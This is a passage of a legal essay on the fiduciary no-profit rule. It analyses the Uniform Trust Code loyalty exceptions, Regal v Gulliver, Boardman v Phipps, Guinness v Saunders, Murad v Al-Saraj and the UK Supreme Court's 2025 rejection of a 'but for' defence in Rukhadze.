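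The version of the Uniform Trust Code in the Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* is typical. A trustee's conflicted transaction is voidable unless the trust's terms, a court or the beneficiary allowed it, or the beneficiary sued too late. But a bank may deposit trust money with itself if this is fair to the beneficiaries. It may also invest the money in a mutual fund to which it provides paid services, and no conflict is presumed if the investment meets the ordinary standard of prudence. If it earns fees for advising or managing the fund, it must tell beneficiaries at least once a year how those fees are calculated. For other proposed deals, the court can appoint a special fiduciary to decide in the trustee's place. The Illinois General Assembly's *Duty of loyalty* also allows approval through a settlement agreement made outside court.

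Langbein argues that these exceptions serve beneficiaries, because small trusts need pooled funds to spread their risks. He discloses that he helped draft the code and consulted for a large mutual fund organisation. He concedes that the industry lobbied for the fund exception, but doubts that lobbying explains it, since banks still face other burdens, such as the higher standard of care for professional trustees. The US Department of Labor, which he considers less open to the industry's influence, has allowed pension plans to make similar investments since 1977.

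The mutual fund exception fits the argument from hidden facts fairly well. Mutual funds publish their prices daily, and a beneficiary can compare their fees and returns with those of rival funds. No similar comparison is possible for a house that never went on the market. It may still be impossible to prove why the bank chose its own fund. The legislatures accepted that uncertainty in return for cheaper diversification, and still let beneficiaries challenge the investment as imprudent or disloyal.

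## Liability without dishonesty in Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver and Boardman v Phipps

American legislatures exempted banks' routine conflicts by statute, but English courts made no similar exception for honest fiduciaries who invested their own money in a venture that their principal apparently could not afford. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, settled the point in two cases. In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver*, four company directors had to hand over a profit although nobody had proved them dishonest. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a solicitor and a member of his client's family had to share their profit although their work had also brought the family estate £47,000. The UK Supreme Court refused in *Rukhadze* to overrule either decision.

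### The cinema leases

Regal owned a successful cinema in Hastings and had twenty shareholders. According to the House of Lords judgments in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), its directors planned in the summer of 1935 to lease two smaller cinemas nearby, the Elite and the Cinema de Luxe, and perhaps sell all three together. A new subsidiary, Hastings Amalgamated Cinemas, would take the lease and have 5,000 shares of £1 each. Regal would pay cash for 2,000 of them and receive the rest in return for its services, so the subsidiary's entire value would belong to Regal.

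The landlord wanted someone to guarantee the rent, which would rise to £5,000 a year. On 18 September the directors said they would guarantee it jointly until investors had put £5,000 into the subsidiary. By 2 October some of them had changed their minds, and Gulliver, the chairman, objected to giving a guarantee. Without a guarantee, the subsidiary needed the full £5,000 in cash. The directors decided that Regal could provide only £2,000, and they raised the other £3,000 from themselves, Regal's solicitor and some of Gulliver's contacts.

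| Who took shares | Number | Result in the House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Regal | 2,000 | Claimant |
| The directors Bobby, Griffiths, Bassett and Bentley | 500 each | Each had to pay £1,402 1s 8d with interest |
| Three buyers found by Gulliver | 500 in all | Gulliver not liable |
| Garton, Regal's solicitor | 500 | Not liable |

The sale of the cinemas fell through, but on 24 October a group of investors agreed to buy the shares in both companies. They paid £3 16s 1d (about £3.80) for each Amalgamated share that Regal did not own, so the sellers made about £2.80 on each £1 share in three weeks. The investors appointed a new board, and Regal sued its old directors and solicitor.

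The lower courts found for the defendants. The Court of Appeal held that once the directors had honestly decided that Regal could afford no more than £2,000, they were free to buy the remaining shares themselves. The House of Lords unanimously reversed that decision and held the four directors who had bought shares liable. Lord Russell of Killowen held that their liability arose from "the mere fact of a profit", because they had obtained the shares only through being directors and while acting as directors. It did not depend on bad faith, on whether the profit would otherwise have gone to Regal, or on whether Regal had lost or gained. Lord Macmillan accepted that they had no duty to acquire the shares for Regal, and noted that nobody accused them of wrongdoing.

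### Whether Regal could have found £3,000

At the same meeting the directors accepted an offer of £92,500 for the three cinemas, including £77,500 for the one Regal already owned. With an asset like that, Regal might have borrowed £3,000 or asked its shareholders for it. The directors could have lent Regal the money, or given the guarantee they had offered two weeks earlier. None of the judges in the House of Lords described any attempt to borrow.

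The offer also valued the lease of the two smaller cinemas at £15,000. The company about to own that lease had 5,000 shares, so the lease was worth £3 a share. An honest director might well have been frightened of guaranteeing £5,000 a year on a 35-year lease. A director who had worked out the £3 value had another reason to prefer buying shares at £1, but would have voted for the same resolution.

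The minutes recorded a Regal board meeting and an Amalgamated board meeting, both at 3 p.m. on the same day. Gulliver testified that the Amalgamated meeting ended before the Regal one began, whereas Bentley remembered a single discussion. Viscount Sankey found it hard to say which company a director was acting for at any given moment.

The trial judge's finding on honesty was also limited. He thought Regal had to prove fraud as in a criminal case and decided that it had not, so a director could still have had mixed motives. In the House of Lords, Regal's counsel dropped the issue, and the judges assumed that all the directors had acted in good faith.

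Lord Wright argued that in most cases a court cannot adequately investigate whether the principal has lost anything, because the facts are hard to find or only the fiduciary knows them. Some of the facts are also hypothetical, since the court would have to decide what the fiduciary might have done if he had not been tempted. In *Regal*, the court would have had to decide how hard the directors would have looked for £3,000 if they could not have bought the shares themselves, which better minutes would not have shown.

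He also quoted *Parker v McKenna* (1874), in which a bank's directors had made a profit on a new issue of its shares. Lord Justice James held that a court should not hear evidence about whether the principal had suffered, because no agent should be able to expose a principal to "the danger of such an enquiry". The danger includes more than a wrong answer, since the principal would also have to pay for the inquiry and argue about facts that the fiduciary knew much better.

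Lord Wright was the only judge who developed the argument about proof. Lord Russell and Lord Porter quoted Lord Eldon's remark on it in *Ex parte James*, but Lord Russell relied mainly on the source of the profit. Lord Wright spoke only of "most cases", and two courts had already examined the directors' conduct in this one. His argument therefore supports a strict rule for directors in general more than it supports the view that an inquiry would have failed in *Regal* itself.

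### The chairman, the solicitor and the new owners

Gulliver escaped liability because the court found he had made no profit. The buyers he found were a Swiss company, a land company and a friend, Miss Geering. He owned some shares in both companies, and the certificate for the Swiss company's 200 Amalgamated shares was in his name. Regal argued that he was the real owner. Lord Russell rejected this partly because the directors had acted in good faith and did not expect anyone to sue them, so Gulliver had no reason to disguise what he owned.

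Gulliver's honesty therefore helped him, although honesty was no defence for the other four. A court that ignores motives when deciding whether a fiduciary must give up a profit still has to find out who received it, and motives may be evidence of that. It also matters that Gulliver had used his position to give other people a chance to make money. They kept their gains, and the court found no evidence that he had shared in them.

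Garton bought his 500 shares at the request of Regal's directors, and Lord Russell knew of no principle that would make a solicitor hand over a profit from a deal his client had asked him to enter. The directors' request counted as Regal's consent to Garton's purchase, even though they were taking shares at the same meeting and could not consent on Regal's behalf to their own purchases.

Lord Russell said that a shareholders' resolution in general meeting, passed before or after the purchase, would have protected the directors. The twenty shareholders would have been easy enough to call together, and they could have asked why nobody wanted to guarantee the rent any longer. But the directors had only about three weeks before the sale gave the investors control of the votes, and the investors had every reason to refuse approval.

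The judgment in effect gave those investors some of their money back. They had bought the four directors' 2,000 shares for £3 16s 1d each, and Regal, which they now owned, recovered £2 16s 1d per share, so the net price was £1 a share. Lord Porter admitted that this might be "an unexpected windfall" but thought the rule too important for that to affect the result.

If anyone had lost money, it was Regal's former shareholders. Under the original plan, they would have owned all of Amalgamated through Regal, but Regal ended up with only two-fifths of it. They had since sold their shares, so they received nothing from the judgment. The award is therefore hard to defend as compensation, but it makes more sense if the aim was to stop directors keeping such profits, no matter who received the money.

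Lord Russell's one concession to the four directors' honesty was to order them to pay only three-quarters of Regal's trial costs, because Regal's failed allegations of fraud had made the trial much more expensive.

### The Phipps family's textile shares

Charles Phipps, a Northampton manufacturer, died in 1944. His estate included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a textile company with factories in Coventry, Nuneaton and Australia. The Court of Appeal's *Phipps v Boardman* (1965) describes the three trustees: his widow, who was in her eighties and had dementia; his daughter, Mrs Noble, who left business matters to the trust's solicitor, Thomas Boardman; and an accountant, Wilfred Fox, who looked after the accounts. The beneficiaries included his sons John, a farmer, and Tom, who ran the family firm.

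In December 1956 Boardman and Tom Phipps attended the company's annual meeting on behalf of the trust. They were unhappy with the company's results and tried to get Tom elected as a director, but failed. Boardman then suggested to Fox that someone buy control of the company. In the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), Viscount Dilhorne quoted Fox's evidence that he would not consider the trustees buying the shares "under any circumstances". Boardman next suggested that Tom buy them. Tom agreed on condition that Boardman joined him, and Fox said he was "only too glad".

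The will did not allow the trustees to buy more shares, so they would have needed a court's permission. Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, thinks the court would probably have refused, because the trust had no money to invest, was close to its end and would have been speculating in a badly run company.

The two men were not shareholders, so Boardman used his position as the trustees' solicitor to get a list of the shareholders. Their offer used information from the annual meeting to criticise the management. It did not win them control, and for the next year and a half Boardman negotiated over how to divide the company's assets between the Phipps family and the directors' group. He told the chairman that he was acting for the trust, and obtained detailed trading accounts and information about the factories. In October 1958 the chairman offered to sell.

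Boardman and Tom Phipps eventually bought 21,986 shares, paying £3 each for 2,925 of them and £4 10s each for the rest. The estate held another 8,000, which left 14 shares in other hands. Boardman became chairman and sold the Australian business and the Coventry factory, and the company paid out £5 17s 6d a share from the proceeds.

The estate's 8,000 shares brought in £47,000. Boardman and Tom Phipps received about £129,000 on shares that had cost them about £94,500, and according to Hicks the shares they still held were worth roughly half their purchase price. That implies a gain of around £80,000 before ordinary dividends, though accounts of the case usually put their profit at about £75,000.

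Boardman then offered to buy John's shares. John began to ask questions, and in 1962 he sued for five-eighteenths of the shares and profits, matching his share of the estate. He won before the trial judge, Mr Justice Wilberforce, and unanimously in the Court of Appeal. The House of Lords decided three to two in his favour, with Lords Cohen, Hodson and Guest in the majority and Viscount Dilhorne and Lord Upjohn dissenting. Langbein is among the critics of the decision.

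Several judges who found for John were uncomfortable doing so. Lord Cohen thought him fortunate. Lord Justice Russell sympathised with the defendants but said the rules had to be rigid to stop people who deserved no sympathy from escaping liability. Lord Eldon had reasoned similarly in *Ex parte Bennett*.

### What a disinterested solicitor might have advised

Lord Cohen thought a conflict might arise because the trustees would turn to Boardman for advice on whether to ask a court for permission to buy more shares. In early 1957 any solicitor would have told them they had little chance, but by late 1958 Boardman knew far more about what the company's assets would fetch. The answer might have been the same, but Lord Cohen thought Boardman could not have given unprejudiced advice while he was negotiating to buy the shares himself.

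Some evidence suggests that Boardman's early advice was sound. He proposed that the trust buy control before he had any plan to buy personally, and Fox rejected the idea for his own reasons. Boardman's January 1957 letter to Mrs Noble is harder to judge. He wrote that trustees should not properly make such an offer, so he and Tom would make it themselves. He was right about the trustees' position under the will, but by then he intended to bid, and she relied on him completely. A solicitor with nothing to gain might have written the same letter, or might have raised the possibility of a trust purchase again once the trading accounts arrived.

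The evidence that the trustees would not have bought is fairly good, and much better than the evidence about the landlord in *Keech*. It is less clear what the beneficiaries would have done. The widow died in November 1958, before the main purchase, and the estate then belonged to them outright. John could have asked to join in with his own money. Hicks reports that Wilberforce cleared Boardman of any intention to deceive, but found that he had not given John enough information to decide. John should have had the chance to get an expert's opinion. Wilberforce could not be certain what John would have done with it, and would not assume that the parties could never have agreed.

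John was a farmer who took no interest in the family businesses, so he may well have declined. He may also have found the investment more attractive after it had succeeded. Wilberforce would not let Boardman benefit from that uncertainty, because Boardman could have removed it by giving John the figures in 1958.

### Whether a trust can own information

If information can belong to a trust as shares can, then Boardman and Tom Phipps used trust property to acquire their shares, and those shares belong to the trust. The court would not need to look for disloyalty, just as it would not on the property reading of *Keech*.

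Hicks sets out how the judges divided. Lord Hodson thought that the confidential information Boardman had obtained was the trust's property. Lord Guest agreed, and did not limit his view to confidential information. Lord Cohen, Viscount Dilhorne and Lord Upjohn all rejected the idea that information was property in the strict sense. John won by three votes to two, although a different majority of three to two rejected the property argument. Only Lord Cohen was in both majorities.

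Lord Upjohn said that information was "not property in any normal sense". A court may stop someone from passing on a secret in breach of confidence, depending on how that person learned it. In his view, a trustee could generally use what he learned as a trustee to benefit himself or another trust, unless the information was confidential or using it would create a conflict. A trustee of two trusts cannot forget what he learned from one when working for the other.

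Other judges used the word "property" loosely. Wilberforce called the information the trust's property "so far as the expression can be used". Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, compared it to an invention an employee makes at work, which belongs to the employer. Hicks thinks most of the judges meant only that, as between the trust and its fiduciaries, the trust was entitled to the benefit of the information. He points to Gulliver, who passed the chance to buy shares to three outsiders. They were free to use it, which would be surprising if the opportunity had belonged to Regal in the way its cinema did.

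Later English courts have mostly agreed with Lord Upjohn that information is not property. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* (2014), a note for technology lawyers, lists several such decisions. The property argument is therefore a weak explanation for the result in *Boardman*. Most of the Law Lords rejected it, and it cannot explain why an honest fiduciary should be liable for using information that the trust did not own.

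It did matter to the remedy. The published law reports disagreed about what Wilberforce had ordered, so Hicks consulted the printed case papers in the library of Lincoln's Inn. The order declared that Boardman and Tom Phipps held five-eighteenths of the 21,986 shares as constructive trustees for John. John eventually took money instead, because the shares had fallen in value and he would have had to pay for them. Hicks warns against treating the order as proof that every gain from a breach is automatically held on trust, because most of the judges who found for John also relied on other grounds, such as agency or property.

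That warning matters less since *FHR European Ventures* (2014). The UK Supreme Court held in that case, as it recounts in *Rukhadze*, that an agent who takes a bribe or secret commission holds it on trust for the principal, even if it did not come from anything the principal already owned.

### Lord Upjohn on real and imaginary conflicts

Lord Upjohn agreed with the majority that the rule was strict. But he treated the no-profit rule as part of the no-conflict rule, so he thought Boardman should win if there had been no conflict. A well-known statement of the no-conflict rule in *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie*, from the 1850s, covers interests that "possibly may conflict" with a fiduciary's duty. Lord Upjohn read this to require that a reasonable person who knew the facts would see a "real sensible possibility" of conflict, not just an imaginable one.

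He saw no such possibility here. The trustees had neither the power nor the money to buy, and they did not want to. He thought a court would have regarded the purchase as putting more money into a bad investment. Nobody had asked Boardman to advise on it. If the trustees had asked, he could have declined and sent them to another solicitor.

Some threshold of this kind is necessary, because almost any private interest could conflict with almost any duty in unlikely enough circumstances. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of a car company's director who bets on horses in his spare time. He can keep his winnings, but an executive director of a racing stable could not keep winnings from bets based on what he had learned at work. Lord Upjohn's test depends on what an outsider would have thought likely, so it also avoids the question of motive. English courts still use his phrase. In a later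 dispute between a Ms Burns and the Financial Conduct Authority, described in the Law Gazette, a court insisted on a real sensible possibility of conflict.

The test is hard to apply to a solicitor who knows much more than his clients. Lord Upjohn relied on the trustees not having asked for advice about buying, whereas Lord Cohen considered whom they would have asked. But people who have not studied a company's trading accounts have little reason to reconsider whether to invest in it. If Boardman's own plans made him slower to raise the subject, the trustees' silence would be a result of the conflict, yet Lord Upjohn treated it as evidence that there was no conflict.

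None of this was explored at trial. Hicks notes that John's lawyers did not plead the no-conflict rule and that Lord Denning introduced it on appeal, almost as an afterthought. Not every judge in the majority relied on it. For those who applied only the no-profit rule, it was enough that Boardman had obtained the information and the chance to buy while acting for the trust, and that the principals had not given informed consent.

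### Paying Boardman for his work

Wilberforce let John take five-eighteenths of the profit, but his order, which Hicks prints, also called for an inquiry into how much Boardman and Tom Phipps should receive for their "work and skill" in obtaining the shares and the profits. A sum that the court lets a fiduciary keep in this way is called an equitable allowance. Wilberforce thought it would be unfair for John to take the profit without paying for the labour that had produced it, and said that the allowance should be generous.

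Nobody knows exactly how generous the allowance was. Boardman's son told Hicks that it may have been as much as 60% of the net profit, though he admitted his memory was hazy. If that is right, and the total profit was between £75,000 and £80,000, John received less than £10,000. He would have gained more than that from his own share of the estate's £47,000. No other beneficiary was a claimant, so Boardman and Tom Phipps also kept the other thirteen-eighteenths of their profit. The defendants therefore probably kept most of what they made, despite *Boardman*'s reputation for harshness.

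The allowance brings back some of the questions that the strict rule avoids, including whether the fiduciary was honest. Lord Denning said in the Court of Appeal that a court could reward a fiduciary who had done valuable work, but might refuse if he had acted dishonestly or in secret. A fiduciary's honesty may therefore greatly affect how much he pays, even though it does not affect whether he is liable. If Lord Eldon was right that courts cannot tell honest trustees from clever dishonest ones, they will sometimes grant the allowance to a dishonest one.

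The inquiry into an allowance is narrower than the one Lord Eldon refused to hold. A judge can read the letters in which Boardman bargained with the chairman of Lester & Harris and ask what a professional would have charged for the work, without deciding what the trustees would have done with better advice. The fiduciary asks for the allowance, so he has to explain what he did. A mistake about the allowance also costs the principal only part of the profit, whereas a mistake about liability would cost all of it.

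It is harder to decide how much of the profit came from skill. Boardman was a gifted negotiator, but he also had the trust's 8,000 shares behind him and information he had obtained in its name. A judge who awards a professional fee instead can largely avoid this question, because a fee depends on the work and not on how well the investment turned out. An allowance of 60% looks more like a share of the profit.

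A court can grant an allowance even to a fiduciary who acted in bad faith. The UK Supreme Court records that the trial judge in *Rukhadze* let the defendants keep a quarter of their $179 million net profit for their work and skill, which left about $134 million to pay. The four directors in *Regal* received no allowance. They had risked £500 each, but had done little work to earn the profit beyond attending the meeting.

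### The limits set in Guinness v Saunders

In January 1986 the brewer Guinness was bidding for Distillers, a whisky company. Guinness's board gave a committee of three directors power to settle the terms. One of them, Mr Ward, later received £5.2 million for his help with the bid. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Guinness Plc v Saunders and Another* (1990), he explained that the other two members had agreed to pay him 0.2% of the final value of the bid if it succeeded. The full board had never approved the payment, and Guinness sued to get it back.

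Under the company's articles, only the board could grant a director special remuneration. Lord Templeman explained that this was because a small committee, "however honest and conscientious", could not impartially value its own work. The shareholders had accepted the risk that the board might be too generous to a director, but not the risk that a committee might be too generous to itself. He refused to let a court award Ward remuneration that the articles left to the board.

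Lord Goff dealt more directly with *Boardman*, finding the allowance there hard to reconcile with the principle that a trustee works unpaid unless the trust deed says otherwise. In his view a court could grant such an allowance only where this could not encourage fiduciaries to put themselves in a position of conflict. Ward failed that test because his fee depended on the bid succeeding and rose with the price, while Guinness needed his impartial advice on whether to continue the bid and how much to offer.

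Nobody could tell whether Ward's £5.2 million fee had affected his advice. He claimed credit for, among other services, persuading reluctant Guinness directors to persevere with the bid. That might have been excellent advice, but the fee also gave him a reason to give it. The court did not have to decide whether the fee had influenced him, because Guinness won on the facts that he admitted. Ward had to repay the whole sum without a trial of his honesty.

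Lord Goff's limit allows a judge to refuse an allowance by looking at the payment arrangement, without investigating the fiduciary's motives. It is harder to apply to Boardman, who had not arranged a fee with anyone. A solicitor who reads about his case may conclude that if he buys without proper consent, he risks losing the profit but will probably receive generous pay for his time, which gives him some encouragement to go ahead. But he could keep the whole profit by giving full information and obtaining consent, so he still has a reason to ask first.

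Ward also relied on section 727 of the Companies Act 1985, which allowed a court to excuse a director who had acted honestly and reasonably. Lord Templeman said in *Guinness plc v Saunders* that the section might excuse Ward for receiving the money, but not from repaying it. Otherwise the court would be awarding him remuneration that the board had never approved, because he had been honest.

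## Whether a fiduciary may say the profit would have been made anyway

The defendants in *Regal* and *Boardman* argued that their principals could never have made the profit. A fiduciary can also argue that he would have made it without breaching his duty. Lawyers call this a "but for" defence, because the fiduciary gives up only the profit he would not have made but for the breach. The judge has to work out what he would have earned without it.

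Mr Poole bought the house for £400,000 without mentioning the neighbour and resold it for £460,000. If the judge finds that the grandson would still have sold to Poole after hearing about her, but for £430,000, Poole would have made £30,000 lawfully. Under the defence, he keeps that £30,000 and pays over the other £30,000. If the grandson would still have accepted £400,000, Poole keeps the whole £60,000. If the grandson would have refused to sell to him at any price, Poole keeps nothing. English courts do not allow the defence, so Poole owes £60,000 in all three cases, less any equitable allowance for his work.

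### The Murad sisters' hotel

Mr Al-Saraj suggested that two sisters, Aysha and Layla Murad, buy a hotel with him for £4.1 million. Maitland Chambers' *Aysha Mohammed Murad & Layla Mohammed Murad v Hashim Al-Saraj* records that he drew them into the venture by fraudulent representations. He was to contribute £500,000, but instead of paying cash he set the sum off against money the seller owed him, including a secret commission, without telling the sisters.

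The trial judge, Mr Justice Etherton, found that the deceit had won Al-Saraj a larger share of the profit on the hotel's resale than he would have got by telling the truth. If he had been honest, he would probably still have received something. Etherton nevertheless made him give up all his profit on the sale. The Estates Gazette reported that Etherton thought this fair because it spared the sisters from having to "establish precisely what proportion" they would have agreed to pay Al-Saraj.

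In *Murad and Another v Al-Saraj and Another* (2005), Lady Justice Arden and Lord Justice Jonathan Parker agreed in the Court of Appeal, and made Al-Saraj hand over his share of the hotel's income as well. Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, summarises their reasons: taking the whole profit deters other fiduciaries, and it is difficult to establish what might have happened when only the fiduciary knows many of the facts. The judges also put the burden on Al-Saraj to prove that any money he received was not part of the improper profit.

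Lord Justice Clarke dissented because he would have let the court consider the share that the sisters would have agreed to. Arden, who also had doubts, suggested that a later court might soften the rule for a trustee who had acted in good faith and concealed nothing, though this was unlikely to help Al-Saraj, who had lied. She also thought it possible for a modern court to find out what a beneficiary would have wanted.

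### The Georgian recovery business

The defendants in *Rukhadze* asked for the defence twenty years later, with far more money at stake. Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a very rich Georgian businessman, died in February 2008. His assets were scattered around the world, often hidden, and several governments claimed them. His family needed someone to find the assets and fight off the claims, and would pay a large reward.

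Salford Capital Partners, a company owned by Eugene Jaffe, began this work soon after the death, before it had a contract. Irakli Rukhadze, one of its directors until 2009, led the work from an office in Park Street, London, with Igor Alexeev and a solicitor, Ben Marson. According to the Court of Appeal's *Recovery Partners GP Limited & Anor. v Irakli Rukhadze & Ors* (2023), Jaffe promised the Park Street team 40% of the profits, raised this to 46%, and was willing to go to 50% "should we agree on everything else".

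Jaffe and Rukhadze fell out, and Rukhadze's side disparaged Jaffe to the family while planning to take over the work. On 25 May 2011 the family told Jaffe that it no longer wanted him or his companies, and Rukhadze and Alexeev resigned the next day. The three men carried on the work through new companies. In October 2012 they signed a contract that would pay them a large sum once they had recovered more than $500 million. They passed that figure in 2016, and the family paid them off in 2018 after a further dispute.

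Jaffe's side sued in September 2016. Mrs Justice Cockerill held two trials and found that the business opportunity had belonged to Salford. She also found that the defendants had broken their fiduciary duties by preparing to take it while still working for Jaffe's companies, and by resigning in bad faith to do so. She did not decide whether Salford would otherwise have won the contract, or whether the disloyalty had influenced the family's choice.

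Cockerill gave the defendants a 25% allowance from the $179 million profit for the risks they had taken and for what she called an "exceptional deployment of time, effort and skill", words the UK Supreme Court quotes. Her final order, made after a further ruling on the value of one asset, capped the total at $129,576,750 plus interest.

She also found that without any breach the parties would most likely have agreed to share the profits roughly equally. The defendants relied on her findings to argue mainly that they should keep all the profits, because they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and won the same contract. Failing that, they argued from the same findings that they should keep the half that Jaffe would have agreed to.

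| Approach | Defendants keep | Defendants pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full account, no allowance | Nothing | $179 million |
| Cockerill's award, with a 25% allowance | About $45 million | About $134 million |
| "But for" defence based on the expected profit share | About $90 million | About $90 million |
| "But for" defence based on an earlier resignation | $179 million | Nothing |

The Court of Appeal rejected a version of the profit-share argument in 2023. It held that Jaffe and Rukhadze had never made a binding agreement, and that one would not have helped the defendants anyway. A partner who owns half of a venture must account only for the other half, but the defendants had expected to be paid for loyal work out of profits that belonged entirely to Salford. If they could keep the same amount after leaving disloyally, a fiduciary in their position "would have nothing to lose" by breaking his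 duty and might make more.

To win in the Supreme Court, the defendants had to ask it to depart from *Regal* and *Boardman*. Seven judges heard the appeal in July 2024 and unanimously dismissed it on 19 March 2025, but they gave four sets of reasons.

### Lord Briggs

Lord Briggs, writing for himself and Lords Reed, Hodge and Richards, held that a fiduciary has a duty to hand over a profit as soon as he receives it, whether or not he has broken any other duty. If a trustee makes a profit by using his powers properly, the only wrong is to keep it. Wilde repeats Lord Burrows's explanation of this view, which compares the fiduciary's duty to a borrower's duty to repay a debt. It would be no defence for the borrower that he could have found the money elsewhere.

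A judge must still decide which profits come from the fiduciary's position. Lord Briggs asked whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or some other advantage of the position, or to something the no-conflict rule should have stopped the fiduciary from doing. The judge looks at what happened and ignores what might have happened instead. Lord Briggs relied on a 1952 Privy Council case in which a mining company's director argued that the company would have made the same agreement with him if he had disclosed his interest. Lord Radcliffe dismissed this argument as "irrelevant speculation".

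Courts cannot always keep counterfactuals out. In *UVJ v UVH* (2020), three brothers were trustees of an estate that held a tiny stake in three companies. They voted the estate's shares for their own reappointment as paid directors. The Singapore Court of Appeal let them keep their pay because the breach had not caused it. Lord Briggs reached the same result, reasoning that the estate's votes had plainly played no significant part. But that amounts to saying that the majority shareholders would have reappointed the brothers anyway. The High Court of Australia also came close to a counterfactual in *Warman v Dwyer* (1995), where an employee had helped to take a gearbox distributorship away from his employer. The court limited the account to two years' profits, partly because the employer would probably have kept the distributorship for only one more year.

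Lord Briggs also relied on deterrence. He thought the near-certainty of losing the profit was the main thing, apart from loyalty itself, that kept fiduciaries out of conflicts. Under a "but for" test, they could enter a conflict first and justify the profit afterwards. The defendants suggested that a public finding of disloyalty would be deterrent enough. Lord Briggs doubted this because an arbitration clause or a settlement could keep the matter private. He even saw an advantage in the uncertainty of the allowance, because a tempted fiduciary cannot count on it.

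The defendants pointed out that courts routinely construct counterfactuals. Lord Briggs replied that English courts had used them to assess damages since at least 1880, and had applied equity throughout that time, but had never used them when taking an account of profits. In his view this had "nothing at all to do with forensic difficulty".

This overstates the history. Lord Wright in *Regal* and the majority in *Murad* both gave difficulty of proof as a reason. Lord Briggs himself asked which principal would risk an expensive lawsuit if the result depended on hypothetical facts that the fiduciary was more likely to know. But his point about damages does show that difficulty of proof cannot be the whole reason. Courts tolerate uncertain counterfactuals when a principal claims compensation, so they need another reason to refuse them when the principal claims a profit.

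### Lord Leggatt

Lord Leggatt thought the name "profit rule" misleading, because the wrong is using the principal's property, information or opportunities for oneself without informed consent, not making a profit. In his view, an account of profits is a remedy for that wrong and already includes a "but for" test, because a profit that would have arisen without the breach did not result from it. He thought *Murad* was wrong on this point.

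The defendants still lost, because Lord Leggatt held that their essential breach was taking the contract for themselves. If the breach had consisted of their earlier conduct, disparaging Jaffe and making plans before resigning, they could have argued that the family would have hired them anyway. A director is free to resign for any reason, but may not then exploit an opportunity that he was pursuing for the company. To find what difference the breach made, Lord Leggatt imagined the smallest change to the defendants' conduct that would have made it lawful. They would have resigned and left the recovery work alone, and so would have earned nothing from it. Resigning earlier would not have helped them, since taking the contract would still have been a breach.

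Under this approach, a judge does not need to know why the defendants resigned or what the family thought of Jaffe. A "but for" test need not involve much speculation if the court defines the breach broadly enough. The hard part is then deciding which opportunities belong to the principal, a question Lord Leggatt largely left for later cases.

He rejected deterrence that goes beyond taking away the gain. If that were a proper aim, he asked, why not make the fiduciary pay three times the profit?

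### Lord Burrows and Lady Rose

Lord Burrows agreed with Lord Leggatt that the account in this case was a remedy for a wrong, but he would not compare the actual profit with what the defendants might have earned lawfully. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, neither *Regal* nor *Boardman* had considered such lawful alternatives, and he thought both principle and policy justified leaving them out. A note by the law firm Macfarlanes, *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits*, adds that he and Lord Briggs both observed that human nature had not changed since the early cases.

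He was less comfortable with the allowance. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a case note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, reports that he found its uncertainty unsatisfactory and suggested treating it as part of calculating the net profit. He also thought that a fiduciary who breaks his duty deliberately or cynically should not ordinarily receive an allowance. That casts doubt on the 25% allowance in this case, but the Supreme Court had refused the claimants permission to challenge it. They had complained in the Court of Appeal that the defendants offered no evidence of the market value of their services, and that Cockerill had relied on what various people expected to be paid. If that complaint was fair, expectations about a profit share affected the allowance even though they were no defence.

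Lady Rose thought the defendants were really complaining about their formal roles. The parties had set up companies and partnerships to save tax or for similar reasons, and these did not reflect how they actually did business. But Parliament had put the rules for company directors into the Companies Act 2006, which suggested that it did not consider them out of date. Under the Act, it does not matter whether the company could have taken up the opportunity itself. The Act did not govern this dispute, because the only company that had had any of the defendants as a director was registered in the British Virgin Islands. Lady Rose's point was that such a far-reaching change should come from Parliament.

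### If the counterfactual could be proved perfectly

If a judge could know for certain what would have happened without the breach, one of the reasons in *Murad*, that the fiduciary alone knows many of the facts, would no longer apply. Most of Lord Briggs's worry that principals would not dare to sue would also disappear.

Conclusive proof of what would have happened would not affect the argument from duty. If the profit belongs to the principal from the moment it arrives, it is irrelevant that the fiduciary would have earned the same sum lawfully. Lord Leggatt's reasoning would also stand, because proof that the defendants would have resigned early and taken the contract would still show a breach. Lady Rose's reason would be unaffected because it concerns who should change the law. The defence would still fail under Lord Burrows's test, which excludes lawful alternatives however certain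 they are.

The deterrence argument is harder to classify. If judges knew what would have happened and principals discovered every breach, a disloyal fiduciary with the defence would keep what he would have earned by being loyal. He would gain nothing by disloyalty, but the Court of Appeal objected that he would also have nothing to lose. Once some breaches go undiscovered, he comes out ahead on average. The deterrence argument therefore depends mainly on how often principals discover breaches, and much less on how well a court can reconstruct what would have happened. The defence would also weaken the fiduciary's reason to ask for consent beforehand. If he doesn't ask, even a principal who would have agreed loses the chance to refuse or bargain.

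Stevens (2025) says in *Rukhadze*, a message to an academic mailing list on the day of the judgment, that Lord Briggs should have relied on duty alone. Making a fiduciary pay over what he owes enforces his loyalty rather than deterring him from something else. Stevens asks what rule Lord Briggs would want if someone proved that the rule had no effect on fiduciaries' behaviour. A judge who relied only on deterrence would have to give up the rule, but on the debt analogy it should stay, since nobody defends the repayment of loans by its effect on other borrowers.

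Difficulty of proof therefore matters much less to the reasoning in *Rukhadze* than it did in Lord Eldon's judgments. It is still a further reason to reject the defence, but no Supreme Court judge needed it to dismiss the appeal.

### Wilde on "could have" and "would have"

Wilde argues that the majority mostly answered the wrong argument. He distinguishes a fiduciary who *could* have made the profit lawfully from one who probably *would* have. He illustrates the difference with a man who bruises his partner and then says that she would have consented if he had asked. The assault still caused the bruise. The defendants made the same kind of argument when they claimed that they could keep everything because they might have resigned earlier, and Wilde agrees that it should fail.

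The claim to half was different, because Cockerill had found that a profit share was the most likely outcome without a breach. Wilde complains the majority never considered this claim separately. He also thinks Lord Leggatt's imagined scenario was incomplete. The defendants breached their duty only by taking the opportunity *without consent*, so after resigning lawfully they could have negotiated with Jaffe for a share. On that view, they should arguably have paid about $90 million and received no allowance.

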